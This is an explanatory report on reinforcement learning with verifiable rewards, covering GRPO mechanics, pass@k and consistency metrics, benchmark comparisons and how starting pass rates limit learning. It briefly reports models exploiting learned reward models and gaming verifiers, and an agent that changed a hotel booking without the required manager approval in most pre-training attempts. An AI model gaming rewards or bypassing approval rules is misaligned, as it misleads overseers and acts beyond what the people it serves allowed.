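# Why reinforcement learning gains differ between checkable tasks, and how benchmark choice affects comparisons of training methods

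## How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of fine-tuning language models. The model answers a problem several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The program, or verifier, may compare a final number with the known solution or run code against tests. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, an online reference book from 2026, lists mathematics, code, proofs, tools and agent environments as sources of checkable rewards. The same procedure can add tens of points to a model's score on one task and almost nothing on another, partly because of how each training step works.

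### The base model and its samples

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining sets these probabilities: developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

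The base model is the model that the reinforcement learning under study starts from. It sometimes comes straight from pretraining, but sometimes its developers have already fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

Software generates an answer by drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Each complete answer is called a sample, and two samples for the same problem can differ a great deal. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 about 67% and 33%. Reinforcement learning needs some of this randomness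 because it works by comparing different attempts at the same problem.

### One training step

The raw material is a set of problems with known answers or tests. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, describe the standard reward as binary: 1 for a verifiably correct answer, 0 for anything else. A step of training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the most common algorithm, runs like this:

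1. The training software draws a problem. In practice it draws a batch of them.
2. The current model generates a group of samples for that problem.
3. The verifier gives each sample a reward.
4. The software computes each sample's advantage, which is how much better its reward is than the group's average.
5. The software changes the model's parameters a little, so that tokens in samples with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in samples with a negative advantage less so.

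The next step then begins with new problems. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports using 32 problems per step and sampling 16 answers to each at temperature 1, which makes 512 scored answers per step. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so the model produced about 5.3 million answers in total.

What all this tries to maximise is the expected reward, often minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

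$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer sampled from the model $\pi$, and $r$ is the reward. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same. The base model is the natural reference, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far it drifted in total.

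The advantage of sample $i$ in a group of $G$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A small case makes the formula concrete. Shao and colleagues print a test question that asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The answer is $3\sqrt{13}$. Imagine that a model gives four answers to a question like it:

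| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\sqrt{13}$ | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| $3\sqrt{5}$ | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| $\sqrt{85}$ | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. (Software that divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation gets 0.5 instead, and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.) The update strongly raises the probability of the correct answer and more weakly lowers the probability of each wrong one. The four advantages add up to zero. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group.

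Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, which is calculated for the answer as a whole. If the model used a sound method but reached the wrong answer, $3\sqrt{5}$, because of one sign error, training would make the sound steps less likely along with the error. Training also reinforces any muddled detour in a correct answer. The method relies on these errors in assigning credit averaging out over many samples.

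One more piece of machinery keeps the updates small. DeepSeek generated 8,192 samples at a time and split them into 16 portions, each with its own update, so the last portion came from a version of the model that was already fifteen updates old. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the current model and its probability when the sample was drawn. Each token contributes

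$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the objective, where the clip function holds $\rho$ between the two limits. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, gives limits of 0.8 and 1.28. With those numbers, a token in a good answer gets no further push once its probability has risen by 28%, and a token in a bad answer none once it has fallen by 20%.

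### Imitation, preferences and checks

Supervised fine-tuning is the older and simpler way to adapt a pretrained model. Developers collect good answers, often written by people, and train the model to reproduce them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. This pushes up the probability of every token in every example with equal weight, and doesn't explicitly push down any answer. In RLVR, the model generates its own attempts and a verifier checks them, so nobody has to write example answers. But the model must produce a good answer itself before it can learn from it, whereas a demonstration can show it an answer it would never have written.

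A method between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is to sample answers from the model, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune on the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compares this filtering method with GRPO on a model of 1.3 billion parameters. GRPO did better, even when the filtered samples came from the latest version of the model. *DeepSeekMath* attributes the difference to GRPO's varying weights, which include negative ones for bad answers. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of these weights, because GRPO's rewards came from a learned model while the filtering method used the correctness of the answer.

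Reinforcement learning from human feedback also trains a model on scores of its own samples, but the scores come from a reward model fitted to human preferences. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model, a second neural network, to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. Because the reward model only estimates what people want, the language model can drift toward answers that score higher than they should, such as long-winded or oddly styled ones. This is called reward hacking, and it is one reason for the penalty on moving away from the reference model.

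A verifier checks answers directly, so training doesn't require estimating people's preferences. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the reward less noisy, but that correct answers may be rare, so the main difficulty becomes finding any. They also point out that checkable rewards leave out qualities like tone and helpfulness, for which preferences are still needed. Models can also game verifiers, which check only what their designers thought to check.

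### From GRPO to current practice

GRPO was designed to reduce the computing resources needed for training. Proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm at the time, needs an additional network to predict the expected reward, and this network is typically about as large as the language model. *DeepSeekMath* replaced it with the average reward of the group of answers sampled for each question. The rewards still came from a learned reward model. Training on about 144,000 questions, with 64 samples each, produced modest gains, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

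*DeepSeek-R1* popularized the combination of GRPO and rule-based checking a year later. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a large pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so the released model, R1, went through further stages, including supervised fine-tuning and some preference-based rewards.

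The core method has changed little since. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematics with tools, uses the same advantage formula and a rule-based verifier. But later papers have reduced or removed the penalty term. Its weight fell from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omits it, as do *GLM-5*, to speed up improvement, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), to encourage exploration.

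RLVR is now one of several training stages in large systems. The GLM-5 team ran it on a roughly even mix of mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools, using groups of 32 samples and binary rewards. Some of those rewards came from judge models, so verifiers and learned judges are less distinct in practice than in the definition. A second stage trained the model as an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row, in more than 10,000 software-engineering environments and on terminal and search tasks. A third stage trained it for general conversation with a mix of rules and learned rewards.

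DeepSeek instead trains specialist models for separate domains by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trains a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its platform for running code and agents can run hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once. Agents' work is hard to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, attributes the collapse or stalling of long training runs to rewards that are sparse and hard to verify turn by turn.

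Most controlled experiments on why gains differ use open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are much smaller than the largest systems, so researchers can afford to train them repeatedly under different conditions, but the results may not fully apply to the largest systems.

### The benchmarks

A few tests recur in this research, but logic has no single standard. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses several logic test sets, including the two in the last row.

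| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Solve problems from a hard American school competition, 30 a year | The right whole number from 0 to 999 |
| MATH-500 | Solve 500 competition problems drawn from the larger MATH set | A final answer equivalent to the reference |
| HumanEval | Write 164 short Python functions from their descriptions | Code that passes the unit tests |
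| LiveCodeBench | Solve programming-contest problems, collected continuously and dated so that testers can pick recent ones | Code that passes the tests |
| IFEval | Follow about 500 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count | A response that obeys the stated rules |
| Logic puzzles (SynLogic, KOR-Bench) | Solve generated puzzles of 35 types, or apply unfamiliar rules to ciphers, puzzles and made-up operations | A solution that satisfies the puzzle's rules |

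The same training can produce very different gains on the MATH-500 benchmark. Wu and colleagues trained two models of similar size on the same mathematics problems, using the same variant of GRPO and correct rewards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40.8% to 71.0%, a gain of 30 points, while an instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B improved from 32.5% to 38.6%, a gain of 6 points.

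## What a pass rate measures

Gains like the 30 and 6 points on MATH-500 are differences between averages. Each average is taken over a list of pass rates, one for every problem, and very different lists can have the same average. Researchers summarize these lists in several ways, and their choice can make the same trained model look far better than its base model, slightly better, or slightly worse.

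### Averages, best tries and repeats

Pass@1 is the probability that a single sample is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. It corresponds to the accuracy a user gets by asking each question once. One sample per problem is enough to estimate it, but the estimate is noisy on a short test. On AIME's 30 problems, one lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Researchers therefore often draw k samples per problem and report the average accuracy, avg@k, which estimates the same quantity with less noise.

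Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. It matters most to people who can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with unit tests can run eight candidate programs and keep one that passes, but a user with eight different answers and no answer key can't tell which is right. Pass@k also matters for training, since GRPO can only reinforce a correct answer if it appears in the group of samples.

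Majority-vote accuracy measures how often the most common final answer among k samples is correct. Choosing that answer does not require an answer key. Whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the right answer appears 30% of the time. If the wrong answers are spread over dozens of values, the right one wins almost every large vote. But if one mistake appears 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick it. Voting suits numbers and multiple-choice letters, but is awkward for code because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

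The strictest of these measures, usually written pass^k, is the share of problems that a model solves on all k attempts. It matters when an agent changes real records and nobody checks its work.

### Estimating pass@k from a handful of samples

Experimenters usually draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k for any k up to n:

$$\text{pass@}k \;=\; 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

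The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one. With n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight samples, and 15 of those use only the six wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.786. The shortcut of plugging the observed pass rate, 2/8, into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.684.

The shortcut treats 2/8 as the model's true pass rate, but it is only an estimate from eight tries. If a problem's true pass rate is exactly 25%, its true pass@4 is 0.684, but the model might get no correct answers in one batch of eight and three in another. Averaged over all possible batches, the shortcut gives 0.607, almost 8 points too low, while the formula with the binomial coefficients gives 0.684. The formula is right on average because any particular four samples all fail with probability $(1-p)^4$, and it averages over every possible set of four.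 The shortcut in effect draws from the eight samples with replacement, so it can count the same failure twice.

The matching estimate for pass^k is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of sets of k samples in which every sample is correct. When k equals n, the pass@k estimate is 1 if at least one sample is correct and 0 otherwise, while the pass^k estimate is 1 if all samples are correct and 0 otherwise.

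### Two tasks with the same average

A model might have a 30% chance of solving each problem in task A, but always solve 30% of the problems in task B and never solve the rest.

| Measure | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, or avg@8 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@8 | 94% | 30% |
| Correct on all 8 attempts | under 0.01% | 30% |
| Majority vote of 8 | Depends on the wrong answers | 30% |

Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 30% on two tasks. On task A it solves each problem 30% of the time, while on task B it always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. A GRPO group of eight samples contains both right and wrong answers 94% of the time on task A ($1-0.7^8$). On task B every group is all right or all wrong, so the model learns nothing. If training made the model always solve every problem it can sometimes solve, its score would rise to 100% on task A and stay at 30% on task B. Pass@1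 can't predict this difference because it is the same for both tasks before training.

Task B is an idealisation, because no experiment can establish that a model never solves a problem. A model with a 14% pass rate still fails 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Nor can a run of successes establish that a model always solves a problem, since a model with a 95% pass rate succeeds 20 times in a row 36% of the time.

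Real models fall between the two extremes. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* has a clear example. ThinkingBox runs an AI agent in a simulated business, where it talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change bookings, tickets and payments. A program then compares the records with what they should contain. The benchmark has 507 tasks, and Microsoft ran each model 20 times on every one. Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, and Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, had almost the same average:

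| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% |

Kimi's results look more like task A and Claude's more like task B. But Kimi's successes are also quite unevenly spread across tasks. If it had the same 37.66% pass rate on every task, its pass@20 would be above 99.9%, which is higher than its actual pass@20.

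### Temperature and nucleus sampling

A pass rate also depends on two sampling settings, temperature and top-p (also called nucleus sampling). Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a top-p of 0.9 removes the last one. The model then cannot produce any answer that needs that token at that point, however many samples the experimenter draws.

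A toy model illustrates the effect. Its first token determines whether its answer is correct, and there are two options for that token, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. The more likely token leads to the correct answer on half the problems, and the less likely token does on the other half.

| Sampling setting | pass@1 | pass@8 | Correct on all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 50% | 69% | 31% |
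| Temperature 1 | 50% | 92% | 8% |
| Temperature 2 | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The parameters and the average are the same in every row, but pass@8 ranges from 50% to 98%. Setting top-p to 0.8 leaves only the more likely token, so all samples for a problem are identical and the toy model behaves like task B.

Pass@1 stays fixed here only because the effects on the two kinds of problem cancel out. Real answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a high temperature makes a mistake more likely at each one. If every token had a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would avoid one. So raising the temperature tends to increase pass@k for a while, with some loss in pass@1, and eventually lowers both.

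This complicates before-and-after comparisons. Training often makes a model's samples less varied, much as a lower temperature would, so a setting that suits the trained model may not suit its base. Published comparisons also don't always use equal numbers of samples, a problem discussed in "Noise, baselines and sampling budgets".

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier that checks only final answers also accepts lucky guesses, and the chance of at least one lucky guess rises with the number of attempts, k. Random guessing on four-option questions has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%. On AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, random guessing has a pass@1 of only 0.1% but a pass@1,024 of 64%. A high pass@k at very large k is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve a problem in any useful sense.

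CoT-pass@k is an attempt to fix this by counting a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. The estimator stays the same, but c now counts only these samples. If four of a model's eight answers are correct but only one of those four has correct reasoning, pass@4 is 0.986 and CoT-pass@4 is 0.5.

With many thousands of solutions, the practical choice for grading the reasoning is another language model. Its errors also accumulate as k increases. If it wrongly approves 5% of flawed solutions that end in the right number, a problem with 20 such solutions has a 64% chance of being wrongly counted as solved.

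A more basic objection is that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Even a perfect grader wouldn't solve this problem. A model could recall the answer to a familiar problem and write a textbook derivation around it. It could also find an answer by sound internal steps and describe them badly.

A model's written reasoning and its final answer sometimes disagree. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of questions that are easy for people, used a language model to label wrong answers by cause. In 132 cases, mostly from small models, the labeled cause was a mistake in carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, the response derived the correct result step by step and then ended with a different one. CoT-pass@k is a reasonable measure of whether a model writes sound arguments, which matters to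 anyone who reads them, but it is a weaker measure of whether training changed how the model finds its answers.

### How big is a gain?

This report measures gains in percentage points, as is usual, but equal gains in points can remove different shares of a model's errors. A rise from 40% to 45% removes 8% of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The gap between the two MATH-500 results is also wider by this measure than in points, since Qwen2.5-7B lost 51% of its errors and Llama-3.1-8B only 9%.

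The same training effect can produce different gains depending on the initial pass rate. If training multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by 2.7 on every problem, a 50% pass rate rises to 73%, a gain of 23 points. A 5% pass rate rises by less than 8 points and a 95% pass rate by about 3. This arithmetic alone could explain some of the variation in gains between benchmarks.

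Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* (October 2026) describes a training experiment that used ThinkingBox's check of the final records as a binary reward. For most tasks the check only compared records, but for a minority it also included a yes-or-no question for a judge model.

The researchers first had the base model, Qwen3.8-27B, try each candidate task several times to estimate its true pass rate. These estimates are imprecise. After three successes in eight attempts, for example, there is a 54% probability that the true pass rate is between 8% and 40%, and most of the remaining probability is above 40%. They kept the 187 tasks whose pass rate was most likely between 8% and 90%, then trained the model on them with GRPO for 50 steps, each with 18 groups of eight attempts. None of the 507 benchmark tasks was in the training set.

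| Measure, 20 attempts per task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 51.70% | 60.78% | +9.08 points |
| Failed attempts | 48.30% | 39.22% | 19% fewer |
| Tasks solved on all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 | 2.8 times as many |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 | 7 fewer |
| Running cost per task solved on all 20 attempts | $24.36 | $8.00 | 67% lower |

The same run thus moderately improved average success, nearly tripled consistency and slightly reduced coverage. Among tasks that the model solved at least once, the average number of successes rose from 11.6 to 13.8 out of 20. The loss of seven tasks may well be due to chance, since a model with a 5% pass rate on a task has a 36% probability of failing it 20 times in a row. Microsoft interprets the pattern as sharpening, in which training makes approaches that already worked more probable and some rarely used ones disappear.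 The base model is behind at k = 1 and ahead at k = 20. "Whether training adds ability or sharpens it" examines this crossing.

One of the tasks also shows an improvement that the counts miss. A traveller asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts before training and left the booking alone in all 20 afterwards. Of those later attempts, 19 passed in full and one missed a tag on a record. This very large improvement, from 5 successes to 19, raises the average pass rate but does not change the number of tasks solved on all 20 attempts or the number solved at least once.

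It is unclear how far the result generalises. Microsoft calls the benchmark out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the training tasks, because the business domains, policies and data structures differ. PyTorchKR found that the code's documentation at the time described the test more cautiously, as transfer to unseen tasks in the same workflow domains. Training and test tasks share a framework, a style and a way of grading. Outsiders can't easily check how similar the tasks are, because Microsoft hasn't published the 187 used for training.

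A consistency score also depends on how it is calculated. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026), the paper on the benchmark, reports a pass^20 of 17.60% for another model, Kimi-K3. Microsoft later reported 13.41%, or 68 of 507 tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 507 gives 17.60%, so the paper must have used a method other than counting tasks. Microsoft now advises developers to state which estimator they use.

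### Consistency near the ceiling

When a model already scores above 90%, it has few points left to gain, and consistency becomes a more sensitive measure than accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues drew six samples per prompt and estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers. The five best of 18 models had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

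Small differences between models on a single try grew on the 16-answer test. On a single try, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, a gap of 6.6 points. On the 16-answer test, they scored 92.4% and 63.0%, a gap of 29.4 points. A few of Claude's failures on that test were refusals to answer, and without them it would have scored 67.4%.

Compounding explains much of this, but its effect is smaller than it would be if samples were independent, because failures cluster on particular prompts, as in task B. With independent samples, Astra, at 97.8% per sample, would get all 16 right only 70% of the time, and Claude, at 91.2%, only 23%. Both did much better. Astra is an extreme case because four tries instead of one raised its accuracy on a prompt only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model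 failed on all six samples, and half from prompts where its results varied.

These numbers overstate how often models fail easy questions in general, because the test includes only prompts that at least one model had gotten wrong. People also have trouble meeting the standard. Individual testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but all four were right on only 86 of the 136.

The measure does show changes that are not visible in others. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a setting that lets the model think for longer, its score on the 16-answer test rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. The probability of at least one correct answer among the 16 was close to 100% at both settings.

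## How the starting pass rate limits learning

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose samples all earn the same reward, because every advantage is zero. This happens mostly on problems that are too hard for the model, where every sample is wrong, and on problems it already solves nearly every time, where every sample is right.

### The chance of a mixed group

If a model's pass rate on a problem is p, a group of G independent samples is all right with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that it contains both kinds is what remains:

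$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |

The model learns only from mixed groups, which contain both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 samples is mixed. Increasing the group size to 64 at that pass rate roughly quadruples both the compute and the chance of a mixed group. At a pass rate of 10%, the same increase raises the chance only from 81% to nearly 100%.

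*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task and every attempt in every group was wrong. Problems that a model cannot solve are common in ordinary training sets. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, 32 attempts at each problem in a standard set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems.

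### How long a rare success takes to grow

A toy model with one parameter gives a sense of the delay. Let the pass rate be a logistic function of a score s:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p)$$

A score of 0 means a pass rate of 50%, and a score of −6.9 means 0.1%. Plain policy gradient, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, changes the score in proportion to the slope of the expected reward. The expected reward here is simply p, so over training time t:

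$$\frac{ds}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{dp}{ds}\cdot\frac{ds}{dt} = [\,p(1-p)\,]^2$$

The factor p(1−p) enters twice. When successes are rare, the average update to the score is small, and a given change in the score also moves the pass rate less. The pass rate grows by 0.0625 per unit of time at p = 0.5, but by only about a millionth at p = 0.001. Integrating from a starting pass rate $p_0$ gives the time needed to reach 50%:

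$$T = \frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For small $p_0$ this is close to $1/p_0$.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up learning when the pass rate p is low. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this division changes the algorithm's objective from p to roughly $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The score then rises at a rate of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is much larger than $p(1-p)$ when p is small.

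| Starting pass rate | Time to 50%, plain policy gradient | Time to 50%, divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 |

The time units are arbitrary, since a different learning rate would rescale either column, so the ratios within a column matter more. Lowering the starting pass rate from 10% to 0.1% makes the wait 76 times as long with plain policy gradient and 12 times as long with division.

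These figures assume very large groups. In a group of 16, the smallest non-zero standard deviation is about 0.24, so dividing by it strengthens an update at most about fourfold, while the formula uses a factor of 32 at a pass rate of 0.1%. The wait from 0.1% is therefore about 270 units rather than 63. Davis and Recht find no general reason to prefer one objective to another. They also point out that no version of policy gradient can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

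### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model treats every problem as separate, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Learning from correct answers to one problem can therefore raise the pass rate on a second problem, even if all its groups so far have contained only wrong answers.

Results on logic puzzles suggest that this matters a lot. Wu and colleagues found that early batches of SynLogic puzzles contained very few mixed groups, and sometimes none. Yet Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.5% to 42.6% on the benchmark, more than its 30-point gain on MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.8% to 21.0%. A few puzzles may have had pass rates much higher than the low averages, as in task B, and learning could have spread from those. The average starting pass rate also doesn't explain why Llama gained so much less than Qwen on MATH-500, where it began only about 8 points behind.

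In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied shared learning in an artificial world. They trained tiny language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. They controlled how often the pretraining puzzles showed this kind of switch, then ran reinforcement learning on nine such rules.

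Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure.

A run's chance of success depended on the expected number of groups containing at least one successful switch, which the researchers calculated from the base model before training. The chance was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35 and 90% with 80. With a fixed number of attempts, very large groups did worse because a second success in the same group added little. A problem that seems out of reach may only need more training. For example, no run learned one rare switch on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight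 times as much. The figure of 35 is specific to this environment, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters.

Some of these results contradict the toy model. Runs that divided by the standard deviation needed about 1.5 times as many successful groups, although the model predicts faster learning. Training also cut the probability of very rare switches by between a quarter and a half, whereas the pass rate in the toy model can only rise. This happened because the key still worked most of the time, so training kept reinforcing it.

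Adding easier problems can also limit how much a model learns from hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, then tried adding 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but progress then levelled off below the level reached by training on the hard problems alone. In a test with just two problems, adding an unrelated easy one greatly slowed learning of the hard one.

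### Choosing problems the model can learn from

One remedy is to drop problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. Its training system samples 16 answers per problem and replaces dropped problems with others until the batch is full. Without this step, fewer problems in each batch contribute to learning as the model improves, and the updates become noisier. Adding dynamic sampling raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain among the steps that took plain GRPO from 30% to 50%, but dynamic sampling was added last, so its effect without the other steps is unknown.

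The samples in dropped groups still cost money. At a pass rate of 1%, the software generates about 108 samples for every group of 16 it keeps, and about 1,000 at 0.1%. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) considers a version that keeps sampling one problem until it has both a right and a wrong answer. This takes 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 samples on average, where p is the pass rate, which is 3 samples at 50% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

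*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that dynamic sampling favours avoiding wrong answers over reinforcing rare right ones. On a hard problem, nearly every right answer is in a mixed group, while most wrong answers are in all-wrong groups with zero advantage. Dynamic sampling drops the all-wrong groups, which barely changes the average push toward a right answer but multiplies the average push away from a wrong one, by about seven at a pass rate of 1% with groups of 16. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the advantages within each remaining group are unchanged and still add up to zero. A bigger drawback is that dynamic sampling doesn't help the model with problems it always fails.

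Developers can also filter problems before training. In the ThinkingBox experiment, Microsoft kept problems with pass rates between 8% and 90%. At either limit, about half of the groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, describe a more elaborate filter for Guru, a training set with six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. They ran a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 16 times each on every problem. They discarded a problem if any of these conditions held:

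1. The weak model passed at least 15 of its 16 runs, so the problem had little left to teach.
2. The strong model failed all 16 runs. The problem might be ambiguous, mislabeled or impossible without outside tools.
3. The weak model passed more often than the strong one. This often points to a wrong reference answer, which the weak model may have memorised.

Mathematics and science had extra rules. The team discarded a mathematics problem if the strong model passed at least 12 runs and led the weak model by 6 or fewer. It discarded a science problem if the lead was smaller than 8, because the science data and the model that judged the answers were less reliable. The difficulty filter cut the whole set from about 210,000 problems to 92,000, removing 89% of the science problems and 24% of the code problems.

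These rules are rather noisy with only 16 runs per model. A strong model with a true pass rate of 5% fails all 16 runs 44% of the time. If both models have a true pass rate of 50%, the weak one scores higher 43% of the time. The filter therefore discards some sound problems. It also sets no minimum pass rate for the weak model, so it can keep problems that a 7-billion-parameter model never solves. Cheng and colleagues found that filtering helped within a domain but hurt transfer to other domains, as discussed in "Which gains carry over from one kind of task to another".

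### Problems that start at zero

An observed pass rate of zero is especially unreliable in training, where groups are small. If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 5%, all eight attempts in a group are wrong 66% of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that the model would still almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts.

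Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, examined zero pass rates based on more samples. Their problems require a less familiar formula because the usual one no longer applies. For example, estimating the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide requires a logarithmic formula, but models tend to extrapolate linearly. The researchers drew 1,280 samples before training for each of 70 such cases, which they call mechanisms.

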